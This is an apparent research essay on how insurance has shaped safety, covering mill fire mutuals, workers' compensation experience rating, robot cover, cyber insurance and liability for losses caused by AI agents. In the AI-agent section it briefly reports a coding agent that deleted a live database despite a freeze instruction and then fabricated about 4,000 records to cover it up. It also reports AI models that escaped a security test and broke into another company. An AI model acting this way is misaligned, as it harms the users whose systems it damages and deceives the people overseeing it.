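The mutuals suffered their largest single loss in a fire at a mill that had sprinklers in only some of its rooms. The owners had agreed to install the rest as a condition of renewing their insurance, and would have finished six weeks after the fire broke out.

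Paper mills show how price and conditions could work together. Their losses were far above average, partly because of a bad roof design, so the mutuals charged them more until the owners rebuilt. In the ten years to 1900, Atkinson's company had no paper mill loss above $5,000.

The mutuals also influenced suppliers. They tested the mineral oils that mills used as lubricants and found only one that was safe. They told the other makers that they would warn every member against buying the unsafe oils. The makers threatened to sue, but a year later Atkinson could not find any of the dangerous oil on sale, even for an experiment. Several members told him that they had saved more on lubricants over two years than their insurance had cost.

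Atkinson was describing his own achievements, and insurance was not the only cause of the lower losses. A few manufacturers had installed sprinklers before he required them. Electric lighting replaced many of the oil lamps that had started fires. The mutuals also dropped their worst risks, which would have lowered their losses even if no mill had become safer.

### Testing electrical goods

Electricity brought new fire hazards, and insurers could not practically examine every wire and switch in every building. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which insurers had founded in 1894, tested a sample of each product instead. If the sample passed, the manufacturer could show buyers and insurers that the product met UL's standard, so one test could replace thousands of separate inspections. The mutuals had set up their own laboratory in 1886 to test sprinklers and other fire equipment, according to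 *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*.

Insurers, engineers and the electrical trade agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association took it over in 1911, and states and cities have since made it law. Local inspectors commonly accept UL's mark as evidence that equipment is safe to install. Federal workplace rules also generally require employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified. Standards that began as insurers' requirements therefore now apply even to factories whose insurers don't ask about them.

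It is hard to say how many fires UL prevented, because manufacturers were also developing better insulation and circuit breakers, and cities were enforcing their own building rules. UL gave manufacturers a commercial reason to make these improvements, but they might have made many of them anyway.

### Why these insurers could act

Hartford and the mutuals paid for losses their inspections failed to prevent, so they had a financial reason to inspect carefully. Factory owners had to let the inspectors in or lose their cover. The hazards also changed slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. Scale and rust build up in a boiler over months, and a switch, unlike driving software or an AI agent, stays the same after leaving the factory. The mutuals took five years to develop a safe, affordable lantern, and it was still useful when they finished.

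The mutuals also avoided risks that their members could not control. Atkinson thought their system was unsafe for crowded city districts, because a careful owner might have a careless neighbour. He believed that without the mutuals, many mill owners' policies would have become worthless after the great fires in Chicago and Boston in the early 1870s, when insurers faced many claims at once. Inspecting one building at a time does little to limit such correlated losses.

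### What one avoided injury is worth

Insurers can also reward safety through price, without sending an inspector. US workers' compensation does this on a large scale. An employer's premium starts with a rate per $100 of payroll, based on the type of work. The insurer then multiplies the resulting premium by a modifier that reflects the employer's own claims. A modifier of 0.90 cuts the premium by 10%, while one of 1.25 raises it by 25%.

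NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains the calculation used in most states. NCCI, the organisation that collects the data and calculates the modifiers, splits each claim into two parts. The first $18,000, called the primary loss, counts in full. The rest, called the excess loss, counts only partly, because the cost of an injury depends more on chance than the fact that it happened. (These are 2021 figures, and NCCI later planned to set a different split for each state, according to SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*.) The formula is:

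Modifier = [Aₚ + W × Aₓ + (1 − W) × Eₓ + B] ÷ (E + B)

Here Aₚ and Aₓ are the employer's actual primary and excess losses over three years, E is the total loss expected for an average employer of the same size and type, and Eₓ is the excess part of E. W, the weight given to the employer's own excess losses, increases with the employer's size. B, known as ballast, is added to the numerator and denominator to limit swings in the modifier.

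Preventing one claim lowers the modifier by:

(primary loss + W × excess loss) ÷ (E + B)

The next table applies this to an injury that costs $50,000, for NCCI's sample employer and for two invented ones.

| | Small employer (invented) | NCCI's sample employer | Large employer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium before the modifier | $10,000 | $82,425 | $2,000,000 |
| Weight on excess losses (W) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
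| Expected losses plus ballast (E + B) | $37,000 | $223,590 | $3,800,000 |
| Fall in the modifier | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Premium saved over three years | $15,900 | $24,900 | $53,700 |
| Saving as a share of one year's premium | 159% | 30% | 3% |

The large employer saves the most money, but the small one saves far more relative to its premium. Very small employers save nothing, because their premiums are too low to qualify for experience rating, which requires about $6,000 of premium a year in NCCI's example. The saving also comes late. For a policy that starts each January, an injury in 2026 would first affect the premium in 2028 and stop affecting it after 2030.

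Most of the reward for safety depends on the law. In *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012) examined what California insurers did when the rules did not require them to adjust a small employer's premium. A $10,000 claim raised the premium by only about 0.5% for an employer without an experience modifier, compared with 15.6% for an employer with one. Insurers largely ignored a small employer's record when the rules allowed it, much as Allen's insurer had done in 1835.

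### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

An employer can lower its modifier by preventing injuries, but also by persuading injured workers not to claim. Small employers can have a strong incentive to discourage claims. Neuhauser and colleagues describe a small California employer whose premiums rose by $12,000 over three years because of one $3,700 claim. The employer would have saved $8,300 by paying the worker's bills itself and not reporting the injury. The range of modifiers they give for small employers, 0.89 to 1.21, implies a smaller increase of about $7,700 over three years on a yearly premium of $8,000, which is still about twice the cost of the claim.

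The largest recent study comes from WCIRB, the bureau that calculates modifiers in California and therefore has an interest in showing that they work. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared how far claims fell in 14,757 cases in which an employer's modifier rose from below 1.00 to above it and in 226,177 cases in which it did not. Any general trend, such as safer machinery, should affect both groups and so cancel out.

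Employers whose modifiers crossed 1.00 had 3% fewer claims in the first year than if they had followed the other group's trend, and 8% fewer by the third year. For injuries that kept people off work, the gap reached 11%. The differences in total claims were statistically significant in every year. Construction had the largest reduction, 15% by the third year, perhaps because some projects don't accept bids from contractors with high modifiers. If so, customers' bidding rules may have influenced contractors as much as the premium did.

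A before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because an employer's modifier usually rises after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better anyway. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by measuring from the year after the bad one, but their method can't rule out a slower recovery. If a factory had many accidents because it had just hired many new workers, its record might keep improving for several years as they gained experience, whatever happened to the premium.

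The study also looked at employers that received a modifier for the first time. Their claims fell by 17% more than those of similar employers without one, but the result was not statistically significant, because few employers of that size had any claims. Neuhauser and colleagues studied almost the same question with a larger sample, comparing employers just above and just below the size at which experience rating begins. WorkCompCentral reports that they estimated a 6% to 9% reduction in losses.

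To test whether employers were hiding claims, Neuhauser and colleagues looked at the average cost of a claim. Employers have most to gain from hiding small claims, so doing this should have raised the average. The average did not change, and the researchers concluded that workplaces had become safer. But employers might have hidden small claims while also cutting the cost of large ones, for example by contesting them or bringing people back to work sooner, which could have left the average unchanged.

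Canadian evidence gives more reason for doubt. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) studied a modest experience-rating scheme that British Columbia introduced in 1986. Short-term disability claims and claims for medical care alone became less common, but the cost of most types of claim did not change. Short-term and medical-only claims are the easiest to discourage, though they may also be for the injuries that are easiest to prevent. A separate study in the province found that workers often did not claim for work injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating*.

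In 2004 Ontario made premiums much more sensitive to claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 to measure the effect. Several kinds of claim fell after the change, but they had already been falling, and the mixed pattern suggested that some firms were managing claims rather than preventing injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that claims fell further in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia.

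Experience rating probably prevents some injuries. The Californian studies suggest that it reduces claims by somewhat less than 10%, and the reduction in injuries is likely to be smaller, since nobody has ruled out that employers suppress claims. Mansfield (2012) reviewed the research and found that economists often leave open whether fewer claims mean safer workplaces. Employers can also try to hire people who seem less likely to claim. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* summarises research on disability insurance that found this response.

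Employers would find it harder to mislead an inspector than to manipulate a pricing formula, but few workers' compensation insurers seem to rely on inspections. *The Role of Private Insurance in Governing Work-Related Risks*, a survey of research from several Western countries, found very few examples of insurers monitoring workplaces directly. Hartford, by contrast, inspected the boilers it insured, so it could identify dangerous ones before they led to claims.

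### Do high premiums sell robots?

None of these studies measured whether employers bought robots, so they give no direct evidence that workers' compensation premiums speed up automation. Zhang and colleagues treat automation as one of the long-term causes of falling claims, which is a reason for premiums to fall after a factory automates but doesn't show that premiums led it to automate.

Comparing premiums with wages suggests that insurance usually has little effect on whether factories automate. In September 2022 the average California workers' compensation rate for manufacturing was $4.26 per $100 of payroll, before insurers' expenses and profit. That is $2,130 for a worker paid $50,000 a year, or about $3,200 if expenses and profit add half as much again. A robot that replaced the worker would therefore save $50,000 in wages and $3,200 in premium. Lockton's *Strong results continue,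 but insurers' margins are shrinking* reports that California rates rose by 8.7% in September 2025 and again in 2026. Even if rates doubled, the premium would be only about 13% of the wage.

For very dangerous work, insurance can cost enough to justify automation. NCCI's guide includes a roofing company that pays $63.17 per $100 of roofers' wages and has a modifier of 1.25, so insuring a roofer paid $50,000 costs about $39,500 a year. A machine that replaced that roofer and cost $70,000 a year to run would save money only if the savings included insurance as well as wages. NCCI chose the figures to teach the method, so they may be higher than what most roofing companies pay, and roofing is much harder to automate than production line work.

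One job may also cause a large share of a factory's injuries. Suppose a factory employs 200 people at $50,000 each and pays $426,000 a year for workers' compensation, and that two workers on an old press account for a fifth of the claims. If the premium fully reflected the injuries, replacing both workers with a robot would eventually save $85,000 a year in insurance, nearly as much as their wages. The modifier would reduce the premium by only part of this amount, starting about two years later. A better guard on the press might also prevent most of the injuries and would be much cheaper than a robot.

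### Robots and injuries

Robots seem to make factory work safer. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared US local labour markets whose industries had adopted robots at different rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. If each injury cost $30,000 (an invented figure), the reduction would save $360 per worker a year, less than 1% of a $50,000 wage.

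The same areas had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, and more mental health problems. Fear of losing work is a plausible reason, although areas that adopt many robots may have other economic troubles, and the researchers could not fully separate their effects from those of the robots. In Germany, where the researchers could follow the same people over time, more exposure to robots reduced the physical demands of work by 4% and disability by 5%. It had no significant effect on mental health, perhaps because German workers had less reason to fear for their jobs.

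Workers' compensation premiums largely do not reflect the harm found in the United States. Workers who lose their jobs leave the employer's payroll, and an insurer would rarely have to pay for a former worker's addiction. A factory could therefore receive a lower premium for automation that left some of its former workers worse off.

Robots can also replace one kind of injury with another. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers walk less but may repeat the same movements faster. Because the modifier gives more weight to the number of claims, the extra minor injuries would cancel part of the insurance saving. The effect would be smaller for injuries that need only medical treatment, since NCCI counts just 30% of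 their cost.

### Robot insurance in 2026

A factory that buys a robot may also have to insure it. Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, a large Japanese insurer, planned to start selling a policy for AI robots in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The policy covers repairs and claims from other people for injury or property damage. If a robot breaks down, it also pays the wages of replacement workers or the cost of renting another robot.

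Tokio Marine's policy for AI robots costs about 20% more than conventional industrial cover. Some of the difference may be a charge for uncertainty, but the policy also covers more than repairs and liability, so the higher premium does not show that Tokio Marine considers AI robots 20% more dangerous. If conventional cover cost $2,000 a year (an invented figure), the new policy would cost $400 more. That would hardly discourage a factory owner who expected to save a worker's wages, and the promise to pay for replacement workers might reassure an owner who feared a breakdown.

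The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month. Like hourly drone cover, this suits occasional users, such as a company that rents a robot for a trade fair. But it can lead to adverse selection. A customer might insure the robot for a day in a crowded hall and leave it uninsured for a quiet week in the workshop, so a price based on the risk of an average day would be too low.

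Insurers that want to set conditions for factory robots can refer to ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. One part applies to the robot's manufacturer and the other to the company that installs it. The 2025 revision, the first since 2011, added detailed requirements for safety functions and cybersecurity. It also incorporated guidance on collaborative robots, which work close to people without a fence, including limits on how hard these robots may press or strike a person.

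The revised ISO 10218 standard applies the word "collaborative" to the task rather than the robot. A light, slow arm may be safe beside a worker when it carries a cardboard box but dangerous when it carries a knife. An insurer that gave a discount for a particular model would miss this difference. It would need to know what the robot holds, how fast it moves and who stands nearby. The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for industrial robots, which leaves insurers and customers more room to make ISO 10218 a de facto standard.

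The standard is less useful for humanoid robots. Cutting the power is a common way to make an industrial arm safe in an emergency, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance to stay upright.

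## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and other failures of a company's computer systems. It is the closest test so far of whether insurers can set safety rules for software that changes quickly. A computer network, unlike a boiler, can become unsafe overnight if someone finds a flaw in a program it runs. Criminals also change their methods when companies improve their defences.

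In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy network insurance and that insurers would offer discounts for replacing insecure software. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, describe how US and European officials took up the idea from 2012, based largely on opinion rather than evidence. The Washington think tank FDD (2019) still hoped that basic policies could improve security across society for a fraction of what attacks cost.

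The first cyber insurers worked much as the boiler insurers had. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that AIG gave a 25% discount to customers that passed an outside security audit. The broker InsureTrust had auditors test clients' networks and tell them how to rebuild them. In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on preventing losses. Pricing was much cruder. AIG estimated how often an attack would shut down a business, and for how long, by comparing it with a fire, and one of its executives later called this "a complete guess".

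### Shorter questionnaires

The guesses were very profitable. An insurer's loss ratio is the cost of its claims divided by its premiums, and AIG's was reportedly 11% around 2000. As late as 2018, the median for US cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and liability insurance in general. These profits attracted more insurers, which competed by replacing audits with questionnaires. Companies chose the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required controls.

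Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND and several colleagues examined 235 documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Woods and Moore report that 45% of the pricing formulas did not include security. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, according to the study's abstract. Application forms contained only rudimentary questions about a company's technology, and policies barely changed between 2007 and 2017. Schneier (2017) posted the abstract in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, 16 years after his forecast.

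The filings do not show everything insurers knew, because larger customers often answered underwriters' questions by phone instead of filling in a form. But the nine Lloyd's underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed could not say how much any single control was worth. One explained that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Some also said that customers left questions unanswered.

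Even a generous premium discount would seldom cover the cost of better security. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for an association of insurers, give the example of a company that could save $10,000 in premium by spending $100,000 on security. As with automation, the saving on insurance is usually too small to determine whether a company invests.

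Cyber insurers also rarely enforced the conditions they set. Aviation insurers have refused to pay when a pilot skipped simulator training, and courts have supported them. Columbia Casualty tried something similar with Cottage Health System, which had kept factory default settings and used software too old to patch, despite stating otherwise in its application. The case was the first of its kind, and many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated such terms out of the contract.

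Brokers had little reason to ask for stricter conditions. They usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they earn less if a customer accepts more obligations in return for a lower price. Insurers could not easily agree on a strict joint standard either, because it would probably break competition law. Card companies have a joint security standard and can cut off shops that break it. Even so, after nearly every high-profile card theft, investigators found that the breached company had not complied.

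### The ransomware losses

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. From 2018 it became the largest source of cyber claims. The average ransom paid by US businesses rose from under $10,000 in late 2018 to more than $178,000 by mid-2020, according to Kenneally (2022). Ransomware gangs attacked businesses of every size, whereas earlier data thieves had mostly targeted large companies with millions of card numbers.

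The table shows loss ratios from regulatory data that Woods and Wolff collected. The last row gives each year's median across the 14 or 15 large insurers with figures for that year.

| Loss ratio | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% |
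| **Median** | 25% | 33% | 57% | 73% | 51% |

In 2021 AIG's cyber claims cost $1.31 for every dollar of premium, before it paid its staff or brokers. Insurers raised prices sharply. Intelligent CIO, a trade magazine, reported that customers were paying more for less cover, with higher deductibles, and that insurers were demanding better security.

Insurers commonly demanded multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. They also asked about backups, which let a company restore its files without paying a ransom. Allianz refused to cover one airport partly because the airport lacked MFA for remote access and managed its backups badly. But insurers still had little evidence about which controls worked. One told researchers that it had overhauled its ransomware underwriting based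 on "my understanding and not from real data".

The fall in loss ratios in 2022 does not show that the new requirements worked. If prices had risen by 43% and claims had stayed the same, the median loss ratio would have dropped from 73% to 51% without any company becoming more secure. The 13 insurers with figures for both years collected about a third more in premiums in 2022, because of both higher prices and new customers. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the gangs.

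Critics also accuse insurers of contributing to ransomware attacks by paying ransoms. Suppose that the ransom is $178,000 and that restoring a company's systems would cost $500,000 (an invented figure). An insurer liable for either saves $322,000 by paying the ransom. The payment helps to fund attacks on other companies, but most of them are insured elsewhere or uninsured, so the insurer bears little of the cost of those attacks.

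Uninsured companies also have to decide whether to pay a ransom, and may have no one to help them recover. Pain and Romanosky describe a public body that avoided paying after its insurer brought in investigators, though the insurer chose the case as a success story. Almost half of the policies in Romanosky's earlier sample excluded extortion. Insurance probably made some ransoms easier to pay. To show that it drove the ransomware boom, researchers would need to compare similar insured and uninsured victims by how often they paid and how much.

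### Which controls reduce claims?

One insurer scanned its customers' networks from outside and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020. Ransomware losses were rising elsewhere at the time, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed.

A study by the broker Marsh found that companies that regularly test their plans for responding to an attack are significantly less likely to make a breach claim. Like the buyers of collision warning for trucks, these companies may simply be more careful in general.

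The evidence for MFA and backups comes largely from reviews of past attacks. A US non-profit that tracks identity theft judged that MFA would have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024. Allianz concluded that basic controls, including MFA, backups and prompt patching, could have prevented many of its large claims. These reviews leave out companies that were not attacked. If 80% of victims lacked MFA, that would be strong evidence that MFA works only if a far smaller share of other companies lacked it. Both controls are still worth requiring because MFA makes a stolen password much less useful and a tested backup makes it easier to refuse a ransom. But a backup does not help when a gang threatens to publish stolen files.

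Surveys suggest that insurers' demands changed what companies bought. In one, 96% of companies had bought a security product before an insurer approved them, and in another, 76% had increased their security spending in order to apply. Both surveys came from security vendors, and neither shows that the purchases prevented attacks.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen examined data from one of the largest US brokers to find out how insurers select customers. Specialist firms scan companies' networks from outside and give them security scores, which help predict attacks. In 2021 and 2022, these scores did not significantly affect who got cover, while companies' own questionnaire answers did. The scores also did not meaningfully change premiums. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold.

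Even when insurers had the most bargaining power, they relied heavily on what applicants told them. Pain and Romanosky offer a partial defence: usually only large insurers have access to the scores, and scoring firms sometimes revise them after an attack. Ning also found no sign that companies became less secure after buying insurance.

### Thirteen quarters of falling prices

Global cyber insurance prices began falling in the third quarter of 2023 and have fallen every quarter since, according to Marsh figures in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). US prices levelled off in the third quarter of 2026 after a long decline.

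Meanwhile, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge. Lower prices also raise the ratio, and an 8% price cut would explain the whole increase. The number of claims rose by 20% and the number of policies by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. This fall is not clear evidence of better security, because most of the new policies were small add-ons to other business insurance.

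Among Chubb's policyholders with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average cost of a claim doubled to $4.4 million. The expected loss per policy therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000, even though there were fewer claims. For small and midsize companies, the average cost of a claim fell by about a third.

It is unclear whether insurers kept their security requirements as prices fell. Trout and colleagues list MFA among the minimum controls that cyber insurers now agree on. Marsh reports that insurers closely examine customers' exposure to ransomware, AI and outside suppliers. Gallagher, another broker, describes tougher underwriting in healthcare in its *2026 Cyber Insurance Market Outlook*. But these descriptions do not show how many applicants insurers turned away. The share of applicants refused each year for lacking MFA would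 be the most useful figure, but nobody seems to publish it.

There are also signs of looser standards. The add-ons make up 63% of policies but bring in only 3.9% of premiums, or about $80 each per year. Even if an insurer spent half of that on inspection, as boiler insurers did, it could hardly afford more than an automated scan. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, down from 38%. That figure includes uninsured organisations, so insurers are not solely to blame. By May 2026, FDD had given up its earlier optimism. FDD (2026) told the US Treasury that cyber insurance was not improving companies' behaviour, and asked for a federal reinsurance programme in the same submission.

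### Do insurers learn, or does competition stop them?

Daniel Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that insurers learned late. He describes two decades in which customers and brokers sought out the insurers with the lowest prices and standards, until ransomware losses created an opportunity for insurers that understood security. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% said that events such as the WannaCry ransomware attack had even a moderate effect on their underwriting, which supports the first half of this account. Once claims rose, insurers acted much faster. They bought or hired firms that scan networks, and in 2021 several large insurers set up a company to pool their claims data. Some now get security data directly from cloud providers such as Google, and this data is harder to misreport than questionnaire answers.

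Trout and colleagues blame competition more. They argue that if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed for minimum standards earlier, MFA would have spread sooner and made the ransomware surge less severe. Nobody can test that directly, but the Lloyd's interviews provide some support. Before the surge, many underwriters already wanted prices to rise so that they could ask customers "tougher questions". They knew they weren't asking enough, but a customer who disliked the questions could go to another insurer.

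Competition therefore seems to explain the weak standards before 2020 better than ignorance does, although insurers also lacked good data. Competition probably affects some requirements more than others. An insurer loses few customers by asking about MFA if its rivals ask too, but it can still lose customers by insisting on inspections or continuous monitoring. Better monitoring does not guarantee better results in any one year. At-Bay, an insurer founded around technology, had a loss ratio of 73% in 2025, while Beazley's was 16%.

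A yearly questionnaire has also become much less useful. In 2018, attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a flaw, according to the security company CrowdStrike, so a check at each renewal could often catch it in time. They now take about 10 hours. Insurers that scan networks all year can still warn customers, as several did about a flaw in Citrix software in March 2024, but only the customer can install the fix. In one survey, almost a third of respondents did not know that their policy included any free security services.

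## Who pays today when an AI agent causes a loss?

An AI agent can do serious damage even when no hacker is involved. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to cover up the loss.

Suppose a small payroll company pays a software vendor $500 a month for a coding agent, and the agent deletes the company's database. The company spends $100,000 rebuilding it and loses $200,000 of income while it does so. It also pays its clients' staff late, and those clients claim $150,000, which brings the total to $450,000.

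### Who pays for a deleted database?

The payroll company would probably turn to the vendor first. AI vendors typically limit what they owe a customer to the last 12 months of fees, and they give no warranty that the software will perform, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Here the limit would be $6,000, or 1.3% of the loss.

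The vendor usually has a similar contract with the developer of the model behind its agent. OpenAI caps its liability at 12 months of fees, and Anthropic's terms are comparable. Both protect business customers against intellectual property claims, but this protection would not help the payroll company. Developers are reluctant to promise more, partly because they cannot fully insure themselves. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

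The company's cyber policy looks more promising, since cyber insurers commonly pay for system recovery and lost income. But most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). The payroll company gave the agent access to the database, so the insurer could argue that the access was authorised. The policy also may not cover an agent's actions if it defines "user" as only employees and contractors. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and the company would have a much better claim under one of those.

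Cyber insurance fits better when the agent belongs to someone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Hugging Face this was plainly unauthorised access, although insurers are still debating whether an AI system meets their definition of an attacker. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI limiting what it could claim from OpenAI, but it would have to show that OpenAI was legally at fault.

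Professional liability insurance pays when a firm's mistakes cost its clients money. The payroll company's policy might pay the clients' $150,000, but not the company's own lost income. The vendor probably has professional liability insurance too, but its insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract's cap holds up in court, the vendor owes $6,000, even if it has $10 million of cover. The $6,000 may be less than the vendor's deductible.

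General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to physical property. Insurers have spent two decades removing coverage for electronic data from the standard US policy, so the payroll company would probably get nothing from it.

| Possible source of money | What it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's contract | $6,000 | Cap at 12 months of fees |
| Cyber policy | $300,000 for rebuilding and lost income | The agent had permission to use the database |
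| Professional liability policy | $150,000 for clients' claims | The policy may exclude AI or cover only the work of staff |
| General liability policy | Probably nothing | Data is not physical property |

The company would bear little more than its deductibles if its cyber and professional liability insurers both paid, and $444,000 if both refused. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the risks of AI agents do not fit neatly into any traditional type of policy, which makes it hard for a buyer to predict whether the insurers would pay.

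### Silent cover

The payroll company's policies may cover AI losses without mentioning AI. This is called silent cover, and it seems to be the usual position. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that two RAND researchers examined US insurers' regulatory filings in 2026 and concluded that insurers who neither affirmed nor excluded cover for AI were the largest group. A policyholder with silent cover may have a valid claim but is more likely to have to fight for it.

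Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. This estimate can only be rough, because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

Insurers cannot charge individual customers for a risk they don't ask about. Suppose 1,000 payroll companies each pay an insurer $5,000 a year for professional liability cover, and 400 of them start using AI agents, which adds $1,000 a year to each one's expected claims. The insurer's total expected claims rise by $400,000, or 8% of its premiums. At first the insurer pays for this itself. If it later raises every company's premium by $400, each company with agents pays $400 of the $1,000 it adds in expected claims, and the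 600 companies without agents pay the rest.

Silent cover therefore works as a small subsidy for using agents. If the insurer doesn't ask about agents, the premium also gives a firm no reason to choose a safer agent or restrict what it can delete.

Insurers had the same problem after the NotPetya cyber-attack of 2017, when companies claimed for the damage under ordinary property policies that did not mention hacking. Lloyd's responded by requiring much of its market to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

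Courts have had fewer chances to test silent AI cover than one might expect from the number of AI lawsuits. Of the 249 generative AI cases in the database RAND used, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, so they offer little guidance on whether a payroll company's insurer must pay for a deleted database.

### What do the new exclusions remove?

In January 2026 ISO, the Verisk subsidiary that writes standard US policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies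 to injury and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work.

These forms would make almost no difference to the payroll company, whose general liability policy would not have paid for lost data anyway. They matter more to a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice.

All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and lawyers expect disputes over that phrase. Suppose a furniture maker asks a chatbot to draft assembly instructions, an employee edits and approves them, and a badly assembled shelf falls on a child. The insurer could argue that the injury began with the chatbot's draft. The furniture maker could reply that it resulted from the employee's approval. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and settle doubts in the policyholder's favour, so either side might win.

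The definition of generative AI may also cause disputes. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), CG 40 47 applies to a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". Lyons worries about a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Such a system outputs only "pass" or "fail", and it is unclear whether that counts as a response.

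Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI from professional liability insurance and from directors' and officers' liability insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. Leung and colleagues compared insurers' public positions with a list of 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's exclusion applied to 39 of the threats and that the ISO forms clearly applied to only 3, though a court could read the ISO forms more broadly.

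Berkley's wording would let an insurer refuse to pay the $150,000 claimed by the payroll company's clients. Because of the word "alleged", clients who blame the agent in their lawsuit may give the insurer a reason not to pay, so their lawyers might prefer to blame the company's poor backups.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, Claims Journal reports. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI causes. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including one for losses caused by an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

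### How common are the exclusions?

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain AI exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but Hinton notes that RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, but filing only gives an insurer permission to use one. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that wider use would probably follow the filings.

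CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that shows how eight types of insurance treat 14 AI risks. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes insurers' retreat look larger than it is, because each type of insurance covers only a few kinds of loss. A similar table for the risks of running a warehouse would also be mostly exclusions.

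In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI concerns insurers' own use of AI, not the cover they sell. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the British regulator to set a date for ending silent AI cover, much as Lloyd's did for cyber. In March 2026 four Chinese government agencies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance.

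### What does an AI policy cover?

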